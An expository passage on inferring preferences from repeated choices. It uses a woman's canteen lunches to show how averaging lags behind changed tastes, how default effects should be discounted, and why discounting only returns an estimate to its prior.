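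An observer who averages over a long record will also be slow to notice that her tastes have changed. Suppose she has chicken at 16 of her first 20 lunches because she expects to dislike the curry, then finds she likes both equally. If she has chicken half the time from then on, it will make up 65% of her first 40 lunches, and a learner would infer a preference for meat of 0.62. After 200 lunches, the share would be 53% and the inferred preference 0.12.

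These results are mathematical, and they apply only to people who eventually learn what they like. Someone who never tries the curry might never find out whether they like it. The woman also can't learn how a chicken lived by eating it. Even if she tries every dish many times, her choices may come to reflect what she enjoys but not what she would choose if she knew more about the farm.

### What discounting a choice does to the evidence

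In the example with two defaults, allowing for the default reduced the woman's estimated preference for meat from 1.39 to 0.69. The difference, also 0.69, is the effect of the default and isn't evidence that she cares about chickens. Her concern for them could still be zero, since a mild liking for chicken could account for all of the remaining preference.

The same is true of any choice we set aside because a driver explains it. Suppose we think, before seeing the woman's lunches, that there is a 50% chance she cares a lot about chickens. We then learn that she eats chicken four days out of five, and judge that this is three times as likely if she cares little as if she cares a lot. The chance that she cares a lot falls to 25%.

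Now we find out that chicken was the default, and that people in her canteen have it about four days out of five whether or not they care about chickens. Her lunches are then equally likely either way, so they aren't evidence of whether she cares, and the chance that she does goes back up to 50%. It rises no higher because discounting her lunches removes evidence that she doesn't care without adding any that she does.

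If a default explains only part of her behaviour, we should discount only part of the evidence. We should treat vegetarian lunches the same way. If she eats the vegetarian curry four days out of five in a canteen where almost everyone takes the vegetarian default, those lunches are no more evidence that she cares about chickens than the chicken lunches were evidence that she doesn't.

A model that attributes every meal to a default or a habit will keep whatever estimate of people's concern for animals its designers started with. If they assumed that most people care a lot, its output will look like a finding that they do. To justify changing the estimate, the model needs evidence that would differ between people who care and people who don't, such as whether someone switches to higher-welfare chicken when it costs a little more.
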